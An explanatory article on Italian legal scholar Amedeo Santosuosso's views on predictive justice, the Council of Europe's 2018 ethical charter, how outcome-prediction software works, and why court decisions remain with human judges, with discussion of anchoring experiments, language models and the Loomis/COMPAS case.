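# Amedeo Santosuosso on artificial intelligence in court decisions, predictive justice and the role of judges

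## Santosuosso and the European charter of 2018

Amedeo Santosuosso (born 1950) is an Italian legal scholar and former judge who writes about what artificial intelligence can do in courts and what it should be allowed to do there. Santosuosso thinks that software can usefully estimate how courts decide, that a human judge should still make the decision, and that courts should turn their documents into data that machines can use. Santosuosso set out these views most fully in "La giustizia predittiva: una visione realistica" ("Predictive justice: a realistic view"), a July 2022 article written with Giovanni Sartor, a scholar of law and computing, for the journal *Giurisprudenza italiana*. The article appeared four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it mostly describes software that learns from past cases and estimates outcomes, and hardly covers software that drafts a judgment on request.

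In part of the article, Santosuosso and Sartor criticize the first European text on the subject, an ethical charter that a body of the Council of Europe adopted in December 2018. They thought its principles were sound but its description of the courts was misleading.

### Career and writings

Santosuosso was a judge from 1978 to 2019, according to *Amedeo Santosuosso*, his profile page at IUSS Pavia, the university school where he now teaches. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists his posts, all in Milan: four years at the juvenile court, twenty-two years of labour cases, and the Court of Appeal from 2004. From 2014 until February 2019 he presided over that court's First Civil Section and also headed its specialised section for business disputes. He coordinated a ministry pilot project on court computing from 2015 to 2017.

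Santosuosso's early academic books deal with patients' freedom to choose or refuse treatment, and a series of articles follows the case of Eluana Englaro, a woman in a permanent vegetative state whose father fought in the Italian courts to end her artificial feeding. Later work covers genetics, neuroscience and robots. In 2004 Santosuosso helped to found the European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies at the University of Pavia, and was its scientific director from 2015 until it closed in 2023. IUSS Pavia appointed Santosuosso to a fixed-term professorship in the philosophy of law in October 2022. Santosuosso has also sat on UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science since 2018, and in 2021 took part for the Italian government in the negotiations over UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

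IUSS Pavia describes the common thread as a two-way influence, in which law regulates new technology and the new technological environment changes law in turn. The second influence matters more for the courts. It leads Santosuosso to ask what a judgment or a court file becomes once software can read it, as well as which tools to forbid.

Santosuosso's books on AI start with *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto* ("Artificial intelligence and law", 2020). The publication list that IUSS Pavia issued in April 2024 adds the article with Sartor, a 2023 conference paper on new templates for court documents, and a book with Sartor then in press, *Decidere con l'IA* ("Deciding with AI"), which Il Mulino published in November 2024. A year later, the programme for the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Presentation of the Book Decidere con l'IA* (2025) listed Santosuosso and Sartor alongside Francesca Fiecconi,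 a judge of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, and the lawyer who coordinates the Milan bar's working group on AI.

### Foreseeing what a court will do

Predictive justice is the use of software to estimate how a court will decide a case. Suppose a dismissed worker is considering whether to sue. A program that has processed several thousand earlier dismissal cases takes in the main facts (length of service, size of the firm, the employer's stated reason) and estimates the worker's probability of winning, or the likely sum. The program does not decide the case. The worker's lawyer may use the estimate to advise on a settlement, and an insurer may use it to decide how much money to set aside. A judge might also consult it, and this is the use that worries people.

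Clients have always paid lawyers to tell them what a court is likely to do, and only the use of software is new. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes based a theory of law on this practice in his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law". He argued that lawyers study prediction, because even a person who cares nothing for morality wants to know when the courts will order payment or prison, and that a statement of legal duty is essentially a forecast of what the courts will do. Few lawyers in continental Europe would go that far, but lawyers there value legal certainty, the idea that people should be able to work out in advance how the law will treat them, and legal certainty is worth little if nobody can foresee judgments.

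In principle, Italian judges are bound only by the law, not by earlier decisions, but in practice precedent carries considerable weight. The Court of Cassation must by statute keep the interpretation of the law uniform, and if one of its ordinary panels disagrees with the court's United Sections on a principle of law, it must refer the case to them. Italian lawyers who want to predict the outcome of an appeal therefore read past judgments much as English lawyers do, though with less assurance that the next judge will follow them.

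### The charter

The Council of Europe is the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, to which nearly all European states belong. Its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ, from its French initials) adopted a European ethical charter on the use of artificial intelligence in judicial systems at a plenary meeting on 3 and 4 December 2018. The vote was unanimous, according to *Adoption of a European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018) by UIHJ, the international union of bailiffs and other judicial officers, which had followed the drafting as an observer. The charter is not binding. In its presentation note, CEPEJ (2018) addressed it to public bodies and to companies that sell legal software. Digital Watch's *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems* adds the legislators and regulators who set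 the rules for such tools.

The charter sets out five principles. The first is respect for fundamental rights, which in a court means above all the right to a fair trial before a judge. The second is non-discrimination, so a tool must not create or deepen unequal treatment of groups. The third, quality and security, calls for developers to work from certified sources, in a secure environment, with help from lawyers and social scientists. The fourth is transparency, impartiality and fairness, which means outsiders must be able to understand and audit how a tool processes data. The fifth, "under user control", rules out tools that prescribe an answer. A judge must remain free to go back to the underlying decisions and to depart from what the software proposes.

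An appendix sorts uses of AI into four grades.

| Grade | Uses that CEPEJ placed there |
| --- | --- |
| To encourage | Better search of case law; public access to legal information; statistics for running courts |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Scales of compensation in some civil disputes; online dispute resolution; locating where crimes occur |
| Only after further scientific study | Profiling of judges; anticipating court decisions |
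| Only with the most extreme reservations | Profiling of individuals in criminal cases; holding judges to the mass of their colleagues' decisions |

Predictive justice in the strict sense therefore falls into the third category. CEPEJ neither banned nor recommended it, but asked for more research. CEPEJ took up the same doubts in a long study in another appendix, with one chapter on whether AI can model legal reasoning in advance, another on whether it can explain judges' behaviour afterwards, and a third on the potential and limits of predictive tools.

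### The criticism of 2022

Santosuosso and Sartor's objection starts from CEPEJ's concession, in the charter's own study, that judges in the member states did not seem to make any everyday use of predictive software. They asked what, in that case, the charter was about. Its drafters had scarce data on European courts and relied on a mostly American literature, although practice in American courts was different. The title nevertheless refers to "the use" of artificial intelligence in judicial systems, as though such use were common. Santosuosso and Sartor would have preferred "possible or future" uses. They agreed that the principles matter, but feared that a solemn text about a practice that hardly existed would feed alarm about machines taking over from judges.

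One news report shows what they had in mind. Eight weeks after the vote, Euronews' *AI and predictive justice in Europe* (2019) opened with "Imagine a trial where judges are replaced by robots", added that in Europe this was neither quite reality nor quite fiction, and presented the charter as the Council of Europe's response. This is only one broadcaster, and its journalist could have used the image of robots without any influence from the charter. CEPEJ's own tone was much calmer. The Council of Europe announced the charter by saying that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of justice if it is introduced responsibly. The charge of alarmism therefore fits the title and public reception of the charter better than its text.

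The complaint about evidence is stronger, and Santosuosso and Sartor supported it with their own checks. The courts of appeal in Venice and Brescia had a reputation for running predictive justice projects with artificial intelligence. When Santosuosso and Sartor looked at what the courts had produced, they found small collections of summarised judgments rather than predictive software. These collections are useful because a lawyer who reads twenty summaries on the same point can make a decent guess about the twenty-first case, but the lawyer, not a program, makes the prediction.

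An Italian project that Musella describes in *Giurisprudenza predittiva* followed a similar order. It first aimed to make case law and precedents known and keep them in circulation through human work. Its members proposed trying artificial intelligence only later, to see whether it could catalogue judgments and extract the facts from each. Project titles were therefore an unreliable way to count AI projects in Italian courts.

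### Rules before use

Defenders of the charter can accept all of this and still reply that rules are best written before a practice spreads. Once a ministry has bought a system and judges are used to it, principles come too late to shape the design. The state of the market gives this reply some support. Citing the charter's own study, a CEPEJ working group noted in October 2019 that predictive justice and legal research were among the most widespread applications in Europe (CEPEJ 2019). This is consistent with the admission about judges if the customers are considered separately, since companies were selling predictions to law firms and insurers while the courts bought almost none. Because the charter also addressed the sellers, it had an existing practice to regulate.

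The usefulness of early rules depends on the follow-up, which was slow in the first years. CEPEJ had appended a checklist to the charter, and in 2019 it reviewed draft standards for predictive tools from the engineers' association IEEE. A study on whether to certify AI products followed in June 2020, as CEPEJ lists it. According to CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI*, an assessment tool for putting the charter into practice came only in December 2023, five years after the charter and a year after ChatGPT's release.

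In *Nuove tecnologie e giustizia*, Maria Giuliana Civinini cites a 2022 survey, answered by 19 EU countries, which found "very limited" use of AI in their judicial systems and more acceptance of it in administration than in anything close to the decision. "Possible or future" would still have been an accurate title that year. Civinini writes as an insider, having been president of the court of Pisa and chaired CEPEJ's working group on cyberjustice. The article describes European judiciaries with no real debate about AI, only anecdotes (the American lawyer who appeared on a video call as a cat, the Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT) followed by reassurance that the old ways of judging are fine.

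It would not be accurate now, though courts have adopted AI for different purposes from the one people argued about. In October 2025, CEPEJ asked the members of its cyberjustice network about generative AI, the kind that writes text. According to CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), 46% of the 33 states that answered reported its use in courts, most often for summarising documents and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of cases. The survey covered only generative AI, so it would have missed dedicated prediction programs. But CEPEJ's public register of digital tools for justice shows much the same pattern. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them new in 2025. Of the new entries, 33 offer decision support, a broad class that includes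 summarising texts and calculating compensation, and two predict the outcome of litigation. (A tool can fall into more than one class.) The register depends mainly on what network members send in and leans towards public bodies, so it probably misses products that private firms sell to lawyers.

One of the two, a Bulgarian model, shows how blurred the category has become. It uses anonymised decisions selected by judges to find recurring patterns and inconsistent practice, and to generate draft judicial acts. CEPEJ's 2018 grades covered anticipating decisions but not drafting them.

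The charter's principles applied to generative AI better than its grades did. CEPEJ adopted its generative AI guidelines in December 2025 and based them expressly on the charter, alongside newer instruments such as the EU's AI Act. The guidelines turn the principle "under user control" into specific rules. An AI output never binds a judge, and a judge need not give reasons for departing from it and may opt out of receiving suggestions at all. CEPEJ also warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge who finds the summaries impressive stops opening the original documents. The guidelines exclude AI from cases that call for a new interpretation of the law, and say courts should begin with pilots in routine matters such as payment orders and small fixed claims. This evidence supports the defenders' reply on the principles, which were ready when the technology came, but not on the description of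 the courts in 2018.

In one paragraph of the guidelines, CEPEJ wants procedural law to settle in advance when a system runs, so that judges don't have to switch it on. But in another it insists that use must never be mandatory. These positions are compatible only if the system runs by default and judges have to turn it off when they don't want it, and that default itself puts some pressure on them to use it.

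The shortage of data persists. In June 2026 CEPEJ reported that states had no systematic way to collect and analyse data on how AI applications affect their courts, and that developers often pursued the technology for its own sake rather than to solve a clearly defined problem. AI was reportedly making legal work faster, but CEPEJ had no evidence that it made justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

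## What a prediction of a court's decision can tell a judge

An estimate of the outcome can help the dismissed worker's lawyer, but how much it can also help the judge depends on what the program estimates and from which data. In their 2022 article, Santosuosso and Sartor therefore distinguish several things that are all called prediction.

### Kinds of prediction

In machine learning, a prediction is any inference that adds to the information available, whether it concerns the past, the present or the future. A program that compares handwriting to estimate whether a dead man really signed a will makes a prediction in this sense, and so does one that estimates whether a court will uphold the will. Courts routinely have to settle past facts, so this broad sense covers much more of a judge's work than the phrase "predictive justice" suggests.

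A prediction's use to a judge also depends on whether it estimates the outcome of a case or only a factor in that outcome, such as the risk of reoffending. When the law requires a judge to consider whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime, an estimate of that risk is relevant to a question the judge already has to answer. Later events can show whether the estimate was accurate, at least for defendants who were released. An estimate of the outcome covers the whole decision. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, focuses mainly on criminal risk assessment in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. Findings from that field don't automatically apply to a program that estimates who will win a lawsuit.

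Some predictions that help a lawyer are useless to a judge. Suppose a program finds that tenants lose more often before one section of a court, or when the hearing falls late in the day. A lawyer would like to know this before advising a tenant to settle. But a judge can't justify a ruling against the tenant by writing that this section usually rules for landlords. Facts that the law treats as irrelevant may well make a program more accurate, and accuracy is most of what the lawyer wants. A judge needs a prediction based on facts the law allows a court to consider.

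### From past cases to a rule

A year after the article with Santosuosso, Sartor and Federico Galli, a lecturer in Bologna, described the usual technique for predicting decisions in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (2023). In this technique, called supervised learning, developers supply a training set of past cases, each pairing a description with the judge's decision. The system infers a general model that connects the descriptions to the decisions, and applies it to new cases that differ somewhat from the old ones. Developers usually start with one narrow type of dispute and ask lawyers which facts judges take into account there.

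Santosuosso and Sartor illustrated the technique with decisions on whether to release a defendant. The table below is an invented example of the same kind, small enough to check by eye.

| Case | Injury to victim | Prior record | Weapon | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |
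| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no |

A program can learn a decision tree from such a table, which is a series of questions that each concern one column. The program first picks the question that best separates the releases from the refusals. Here that question is whether the victim was injured, because the judges refused release in all three cases with an injured victim. The second question is whether the defendant had a prior record, because in the other four cases the judges released the three defendants without a record and refused release to the one with a record. The tree needs no question about the weapon, since the other two columns already account for every decision.

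If we add an eighth case that matches case 7 in every column, except that the judge released the defendant, no further question can separate the two. The branch for defendants with a prior record and no injured victim then holds one release and one refusal, so the program can only estimate a 50% chance of release.

Two measures, confidence and support, describe a rule like "no injury and a prior record, therefore no release". Confidence is the share of cases meeting the conditions that also had the result, here one out of two, or 0.5. Support is the share of all cases in the table that had both the conditions and the result, here one out of eight, or 0.125. These values match Santosuosso and Sartor's example, except that the article misprints the support as 0.15.

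A judge would need to see the number of cases as well as the confidence, because "50%" alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If a thousand judges had faced this situation and split evenly, a confidence of 0.5 would point to a real disagreement about the law. With two cases it means very little, and the two defendants may have differed in some way that nobody entered in the table, such as a steady job or a sick child at home.

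### The average judge

The last column of the table records what the judges decided, and no column records whether they were right. A program trained on it therefore estimates what judges are likely to decide, which Galli and Sartor expressly distinguish from the correct decision. In effect, it estimates the decision of the average judge in the training set. If those judges were too hard on defendants with a criminal record, the predicted decisions will be too harsh as well, and adding more of the same judges' decisions will only make the estimate of their severity more precise.

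If the heading "Released" were changed to "Reoffended" for defendants who had gone free, the same procedure would produce a program that estimates a contributing fact. Because that program would learn from what happened after release, it could in principle estimate the risk better than the judges had. An outcome predictor cannot improve on the judges in this way, because its developers score it against the decisions judges actually made and count every departure as an error, even if the judge was wrong.

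Developers might instead use reinforcement learning to train a program to make good decisions. In this method, a system tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. Galli and Sartor note that hardly anyone uses it for predictive justice, because the programmer would have to define a good result in advance. A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but there is no equivalent for a judgment unless one counts survival on appeal, which only adds the opinion of more judges.

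The average judge may still be worth consulting. Santosuosso and Sartor imagine a claim for damages in which the right sum is 800 euros. Half the judges would award 1,000, a quarter 500 and a quarter 1,500.

| Award | Share of judges | Distance from 800 | Contribution to average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1/4 | 300 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 1/4 | 700 | 175 |

The average error is 350 euros. If every judge learned of the typical award, 1,000 euros, and adopted it, the error would fall to 200. The decisions would improve on average even though nobody in the example knows the right sum and the typical award differs from it.

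How much they improve depends on the right sum, a point the article does not pursue. If the right sum is between 500 and 1,500 euros, the gain is 250 euros minus half the difference between that sum and 1,000. At 800 this gives 150, the improvement in the example. At 500 or 1,500 the gain is zero. It is also zero outside that range, where all the judges err in the same direction and agreement among them brings the awards no closer to the right sum.

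In this example, at least, it does no harm, because 1,000 is both the average award and the most common one. The average award is never further from the right sum than the individual awards are on average, but the most common award can be. Suppose the right sum is 1,200 euros, and 40% of judges award 500, 30% award 1,000 and 30% award 1,500. The average error is 430 euros. It would rise to 700 if all the judges adopted the most common award, and fall to 250 if they adopted the average award of 950. A yes-or-no question has no middle value. If 70% of judges would decide it correctly, following the majority removes the errors of the other 30%, but if 70% would decide it wrongly, following the majority makes the other 30% wrong too.

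Consistent awards also benefit individual claimants more than insurers. In Santosuosso and Sartor's example, judges award 1,000 euros on average both before and after their awards become consistent, so an insurer that pays hundreds of such claims spends the same amount and overpays by an average of 200 euros per claim either way. An individual claimant, however, no longer risks drawing the judge who awards 500.

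### Reasons, herds and old law

Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, two Dutch researchers in AI and law, objected in 2021 that a prediction of the outcome gives a judge no reasons. A judge has to decide each case on its own facts and the law, and justify the result. A program's prediction that the claimant will win is based on how other judges decided other cases. It doesn't show that the contract was void or the dismissal unfair, so the judge can't cite it as proof of either.

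Some older programs did supply reasons of a sort. Galli and Sartor describe HYPO, a system from the 1980s for trade secret disputes. Experts had annotated each precedent with the factors that favoured one side or the other. For instance, if outsiders could have obtained the information by reverse engineering, that counted against a finding of infringement. The system compared a new case's factors with those of the precedents and forecast the result by analogy, so a lawyer could see which precedents it relied on. But annotating the cases was slow and easily let in the experts' biases, and Galli and Sartor conclude that systems built on hand-coded knowledge never had much success at predicting court decisions. Machine learning systems predicted decisions better, but often gave no reasons that a judge could use as an argument.

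The damages example partly answers Bex and Prakken's objection. A judge who has already found the defendant liable, and must now put a figure on pain or distress, has few legal reasons for choosing 1,000 over 1,100. Knowing what colleagues award for similar injuries helps the judge treat claimants equally, which is itself a legal value. The objection still applies fully to disputes about liability, because there the parties want to know the reasons for the decision.

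Other critics fear a herd effect, in which judges follow a system's suggestion out of caution, haste or deference to a machine instead of judging for themselves. This would also make predictions come true. Suppose that 60% of judges would decide a recurring dispute for the tenant, and a program therefore predicts that tenants win. If half of the remaining judges follow the prediction, tenants will win 80% of the time. The program's accuracy will have risen from 60% to 80% without any improvement to the program, and in the next training set, the new figure will appear as the settled view of the courts.

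A related fear is that prediction will stop the law from changing. Courts change the law partly by departing from their past decisions, and a program trained on those decisions gives any departure a low probability. Lawyers who believe the forecast will stop bringing unusual cases, so judges will not get the chance to decide them differently.

Santosuosso and Sartor proposed several remedies. Judges can receive training in what the software estimates and how it goes wrong. The software can display competing lines of case law instead of a single answer. Developers can give recent cases more weight than old ones, so that the forecast reflects changes in how courts decide.

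Displaying rival lines of decisions is the most useful of these. In the release example, a judge who reads the two conflicting decisions side by side learns why one colleague released the defendant and another did not. This also provides the reasons that Bex and Prakken ask for. The drawback for anyone who hoped for a predictor is that the software then works as a search tool and leaves the weighing to the judge.

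Giving recent cases more weight works for gradual changes in case law, but much less well for sudden ones. Suppose courts decided 90 old cases for employers and then, after the Court of Cassation changed its interpretation, 10 new ones for workers. Without weighting, the data give a worker a 10% chance of winning. If each new decision counts ten times as much, the chance rises to about 53%, but any lawyer who has read the ruling would put it far higher. Weighting also works against the cure for the herd effect, because judges made the most recent decisions with the software in front of them, and giving those decisions extra weight feeds more of the program's own influence back into its training set.

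Defenders of prediction can point out that judges already work with collective guides. Licoppe and Dumoulin's *Judges, Algorithms, and Jurisprudence* (2019) draws on interviews about one of the first French trials of software that processes judicial databases, held in a court of appeal. It shows that judges were using frames of reference and standard classifications from earlier cases to support their decisions before any algorithm was introduced. A judge who looks up a compensation scale is also, to some extent, following other judges. The comparison is fair, but a printed scale is the same for every reader and can be criticized in advance, whereas a program produces a new figure for the case at hand, which may look more like an answer.

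### An experiment with French judges

Étienne Vergès and Géraldine Vial, two French legal scholars, tested how far judges follow such a figure. The handbook of JuLIA, a European project on AI and fundamental rights in the courts, reports their results. In a divorce case, judges who saw an algorithm's range of 32,000 to 44,000 euros for the sum to be paid awarded 36,380 euros on average, while judges who didn't see it awarded 30,945. In a criminal case, the software made little difference.

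The gap in the divorce case is 5,435 euros, or about 18%. The weight it deserves depends on the number of judges in each group and on how widely their awards varied, because a few generous judges in a small group could produce a gap like that by chance. However, critics who fear the herd effect would expect a gap in this direction. The judges also had a range of 12,000 euros to choose from, which is a weaker suggestion than a single sum.

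The position of the algorithm's range is a more awkward problem for Santosuosso and Sartor. In the experiment, the average of the judges who decided unaided fell below the bottom of that range, so the program pulled the other judges towards a level above their colleagues' average, whereas the judges in Santosuosso and Sartor's damages example converge on their own average. Perhaps the judges in the training set were more generous than those in the experiment, or perhaps something in the file that the program could not take into account justified a lower sum. Nobody knows the right sum in a real divorce, so the move from 30,945 to 36,380 may have been an improvement or a mistake. The argument from average error assumes that the program has measured the average correctly, and there is reason to doubt that here.

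The criminal result suggests that judges don't follow software in every kind of case. They may hold firmer views about sentencing than about money, or the software's suggestion may have been close to what they would have decided anyway, so that following it would have changed little.

Older research on anchoring, the influence of a number on a later estimate, gives some reason to doubt that training judges would help. In an experiment that Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine proposed about eight months on average and those who rolled a three about five, although they could all see that dice have no bearing on a sentence. A judge who fully understands how an algorithm calculates a range of 32,000 to 44,000 euros may still find it hard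 to consider 25,000. Judges would probably benefit more from noting down a provisional figure before opening the software.

### What language models have changed

In the technical picture of 2022, developers train a program on a table of cases for one type of dispute. A lawyer can now paste an entire case file into a general language model and ask who will win. The model doesn't need a table of divorce or dismissal cases, because developers trained it on an enormous body of general text and it can process the documents as they are. Coding cases by hand has also become less of an obstacle. In 2023 Galli and Sartor reported that researchers were still only experimenting with language processing to assign factors to cases automatically, but language models now do this routinely.

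Bex and Prakken's complaint also needs restating, because a language model will give reasons for any forecast. A judge can check these reasons as they would a lawyer's brief, by looking up the provisions and reading the cases cited, which is an improvement on a percentage alone. But the reasons don't prove how the model reached its answer, and a well-written argument may sway a tired judge more than a number would.

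It is doubtful that such a model estimates the average judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students who had taken the same test decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like a judge. This is one case and an old model, but it shows that a language model may not decide a case as judges would. Some readers will think better of the model for that, but it makes the model less useful to a lawyer who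 wants a forecast.

Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, though hardly anyone used it for predictive justice in 2023. The rewards come mainly from people's ratings of answers and from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. It is still difficult to set rewards for legal judgments, because a rating shows which judgment a reader preferred, and no one can check a judgment the way they would check a sum.

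Santosuosso and Sartor's remedy for frozen law assumes that the developer controls the training set. A court that uses a general model can't reweight the model's training text. It can add the latest judgments to its question, but the answer then depends on who chose them. The measures from the release example are harder to replace. The tree's 50% figure came from two cases that a judge could read, whereas a language model may put a claimant's chances at 50% without counting any cases.

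## Why the decision stays with a human judge

In their 2022 article, Santosuosso and Sartor argue that a program that estimates a claimant's chance of winning has not decided the claim, whether the estimate is 50% or 99%. They base this on who has the right to decide, so the argument would apply even to software that never made a mistake.

### "Antonio is right"

Suppose Antonio is suing a neighbour over a wall, and four people say "Antonio is right". A drinker in a bar is giving an opinion that binds nobody. A law student is answering an exam question. Antonio's lawyer is speaking for a client, and would argue the opposite if hired by the neighbour. When a judge writes the words in a judgment, the neighbour has to take down the wall. The student may know property law better than the judge does, but only the judge is legally entitled to decide the case.

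A predictive system is in the same position as the student. It may also produce the words "Antonio is right", perhaps with a probability, and Santosuosso and Sartor call this a machine utterance. However accurate it is, it decides nothing, because nobody has entitled a machine to decide cases. It can get authority only from people, who may pass a law that makes the output binding or follow it passively until the judge's signature is a formality.

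The premise about entitlement describes current law, which a parliament can change, so the argument alone gives legislators no reason to keep machines from deciding small claims. Other Italian writers do offer reasons. Ugo Ruffolo, in *Giustizia predittiva e machina sapiens quale “ausiliario” del giudice umano*, argues that human dignity allows only a human being to judge another, even if machines became more intelligent than people. Mauro Barberis (2022), in *Giustizia predittiva*, distinguishes software that assists a judge from software that replaces one, and firmly concludes that replacement is incompatible with constitutional principles, in Italy or elsewhere.

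Santosuosso and Sartor allow one exception, for online dispute resolution in which the parties choose whether to accept the output. For example, a buyer and a seller who disagree about a faulty 90-euro kettle can let a platform propose a refund. If both accept, the result binds them like any other settlement. The exception is consistent with the argument because the authority comes from the parties' agreement.

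The exception depends on how free both sides are to reject the system's figure. If they can see it, refuse it and go to court, it is only a settlement offer. But if the seller's standard terms commit the buyer in advance, or a lawsuit would cost more than the kettle, the figure is close to a judgment made without a judge.

### Influence without authority

The argument shows that machines lack authority, but they can still influence judges. In the French divorce experiment, judges who saw the software's range awarded more on average, even though the software had no authority.

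Costantino De Robbio (2026), in *L’intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, gives an example from mafia trials. Under settled Italian case law, an accusation by one cooperating witness needs outside corroboration to support a conviction, but a second cooperating witness can supply it. De Robbio imagines a judge who tells the software to find every defendant in the file accused by two such witnesses and write the convictions. In a milder version, the software only finds the names and the judge writes the order. De Robbio considers the decision human, and so lawful, to the extent that the judge adds their own legal reasoning and readers can follow it in the reasons for judgment.

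Even in the milder version, the list of names largely determines the decision. A judge who reads the file may notice that the two witnesses shared a cell before they gave matching accounts, which a list will not show.

A tool can also influence a judge without producing a conclusion about who is right. De Robbio asks what would happen if someone configured a case-law database to discard precedents that depart from the dominant line of the Court of Cassation. The judges and lawyers who use it can't see the selection criteria, so they might never notice. The judge would have no machine-generated conclusion about Antonio to resist, and would make up their own mind after reading ten real judgments that someone else had selected.

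### A machine as Advocate General

Ruffolo would make software's influence on judges official, at least in civil and administrative cases, by giving it a role similar to that of an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice. An Advocate General gives the judges an independent opinion on how to decide a case, which they are free to reject. Under Ruffolo's proposal, the software would draft a judgment, and the judge would have to consider the draft and explain any departure from it.

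Ruffolo's case for this starts from the conditions in which Italian judges actually work. They mostly lack qualified assistants and have more files than they can study properly, and a judge who handled prison matters last month may have to decide a difficult company dispute this month. The software reads the whole file and all the precedents. A published draft would also make arbitrary departures easier to spot. Ruffolo welcomes this because too many Italian judges, in Ruffolo's view, make new law while claiming to interpret the old. Ruffolo answers the objection that lazy judges would simply copy the draft by saying that such judges already skip parts of the file, and that having to account for a complete draft would discourage sloppy work.

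In Santosuosso and Sartor's terms, a statute of this kind would give machine utterances some authority by law. They would not decide the case, but they would oblige a judge who disagrees with the draft to explain why, while a judge who agrees could just sign it. A judge with fifty files waiting would have a strong incentive to agree. Requiring reasons for agreement too would correct the imbalance, but it would use up much of the time saved. The Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 instead freed judges from having to explain a departure.

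Massimo Luciani, a constitutional lawyer, had already raised doubts about robotic decisions in a 2018 article, "La decisione giudiziaria robotica". One obstacle is Article 101 of the Italian Constitution, which makes judges subject only to the law. A judge who had to follow an algorithm would also be subject to it, and indirectly to the people who built it. Ruffolo's proposal avoids a direct conflict because it does not require the judge to follow the algorithm. It is less clear whether a duty to answer the algorithm in every judgment is compatible with the word "only".

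### Black boxes

Critics often object that machine learning is a black box, meaning that outsiders can't follow how it reaches a result. Santosuosso and Sartor answer that how a judge arrives at a view differs from how the judge justifies it. A judge may start to believe one party because of a witness's tone of voice or the memory of a similar case, and none of this has to appear in the judgment. The judge publishes a justification, which sets out the facts, the evidence and the law. Giving these reasons is an act of responsibility, because the judge answers for them and the losing party can challenge them on appeal.

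The law has black boxes of its own. Italy bans dissenting opinions. A panel of three judges deliberates in secret and issues a single judgment, so a losing party never learns if one of the judges sided with them. Sonia Arduini (2021), in *La “scatola nera” della decisione giudiziaria*, also applies the black box image to human judges and argues that how they reach their decisions needs questioning too.

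This is a good reply to anyone who demands more transparency from software than from judges. It is weaker as a defence of opaque software, because secret deliberation has safeguards. The judges have heard both sides, the parties can challenge a judge who has an interest in the case, and a majority has to agree on the result.

Language models make the reply harder to defend, because they can write the justification as well. Ruffolo already objected in 2021 that such reasons would imitate human ones without describing how the machine reached its result. On Santosuosso and Sartor's account, this cannot be the decisive difference, since a judge's reasons need not describe how the judge reached the decision either. The difference is that a model cannot take responsibility for what it writes, while a judge can adopt the text and do so, as judges already do with drafts by assistants.

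The Colombian Constitutional Court took roughly this view in 2024. Erik Longo recounts in *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* (2026) that a judge deciding a health care claim had asked ChatGPT four legal questions and copied the answers into the reasons for the decision. The court held that judges may use AI as long as it does not replace human judgment, under conditions that included transparency and verification. In September 2025, an Italian court, the Tribunal of Latina, held lawyers to a similar standard. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026), it found bad faith or gross negligence in a case where lawyers had filed largely AI-drafted briefs full of irrelevant quotations, and stressed that the lawyers remained responsible for checking them.

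This kind of responsibility means little unless the judge has read the text. De Robbio reports that the tool the Italian justice ministry gives to judges can already write the part of the reasons that sets out the legal argument. Lazy judges have always copied from old judgments, but they at least had to read what they copied. Now a judge can sign reasons without reading either them or the file. An appeal court may catch a bad argument or an invented precedent, but if the reasons are sound, it can't tell whether the judge wrote them or never read them. Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had thought about the case, but they are now much weaker evidence of that.

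### Loomis and the case for public tools

Some software is opaque simply because a company keeps its method secret. The best-known example is the American case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores but not how the program weighed the answers behind them, because its maker treated the weighting as a trade secret.

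Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider the scores but could not let them determine the sentence, and that future reports must carry written warnings about the program's limits. Ruffolo takes the decision as approval of software that works alongside a human judge who can correct it. But a judge can't easily correct a score without knowing how the program calculated it. A judge who has read the warnings knows that the score may be wrong, but can't tell whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

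The same year, journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company answered that a given score meant about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true because an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both measures at once when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

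Santosuosso and Sartor concluded that public bodies should own the tools that courts rely on. Their example was PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice created under a 2018 law to score the risk that federal prisoners will reoffend. It is used by prison officials rather than judges, mainly to determine who can earn time towards early release. The department published the factors in the score and the points for each. Critics objected that some factors would disadvantage Black prisoners, and in January 2020 the department dropped two of them, age at first conviction and voluntary surrender to prison.

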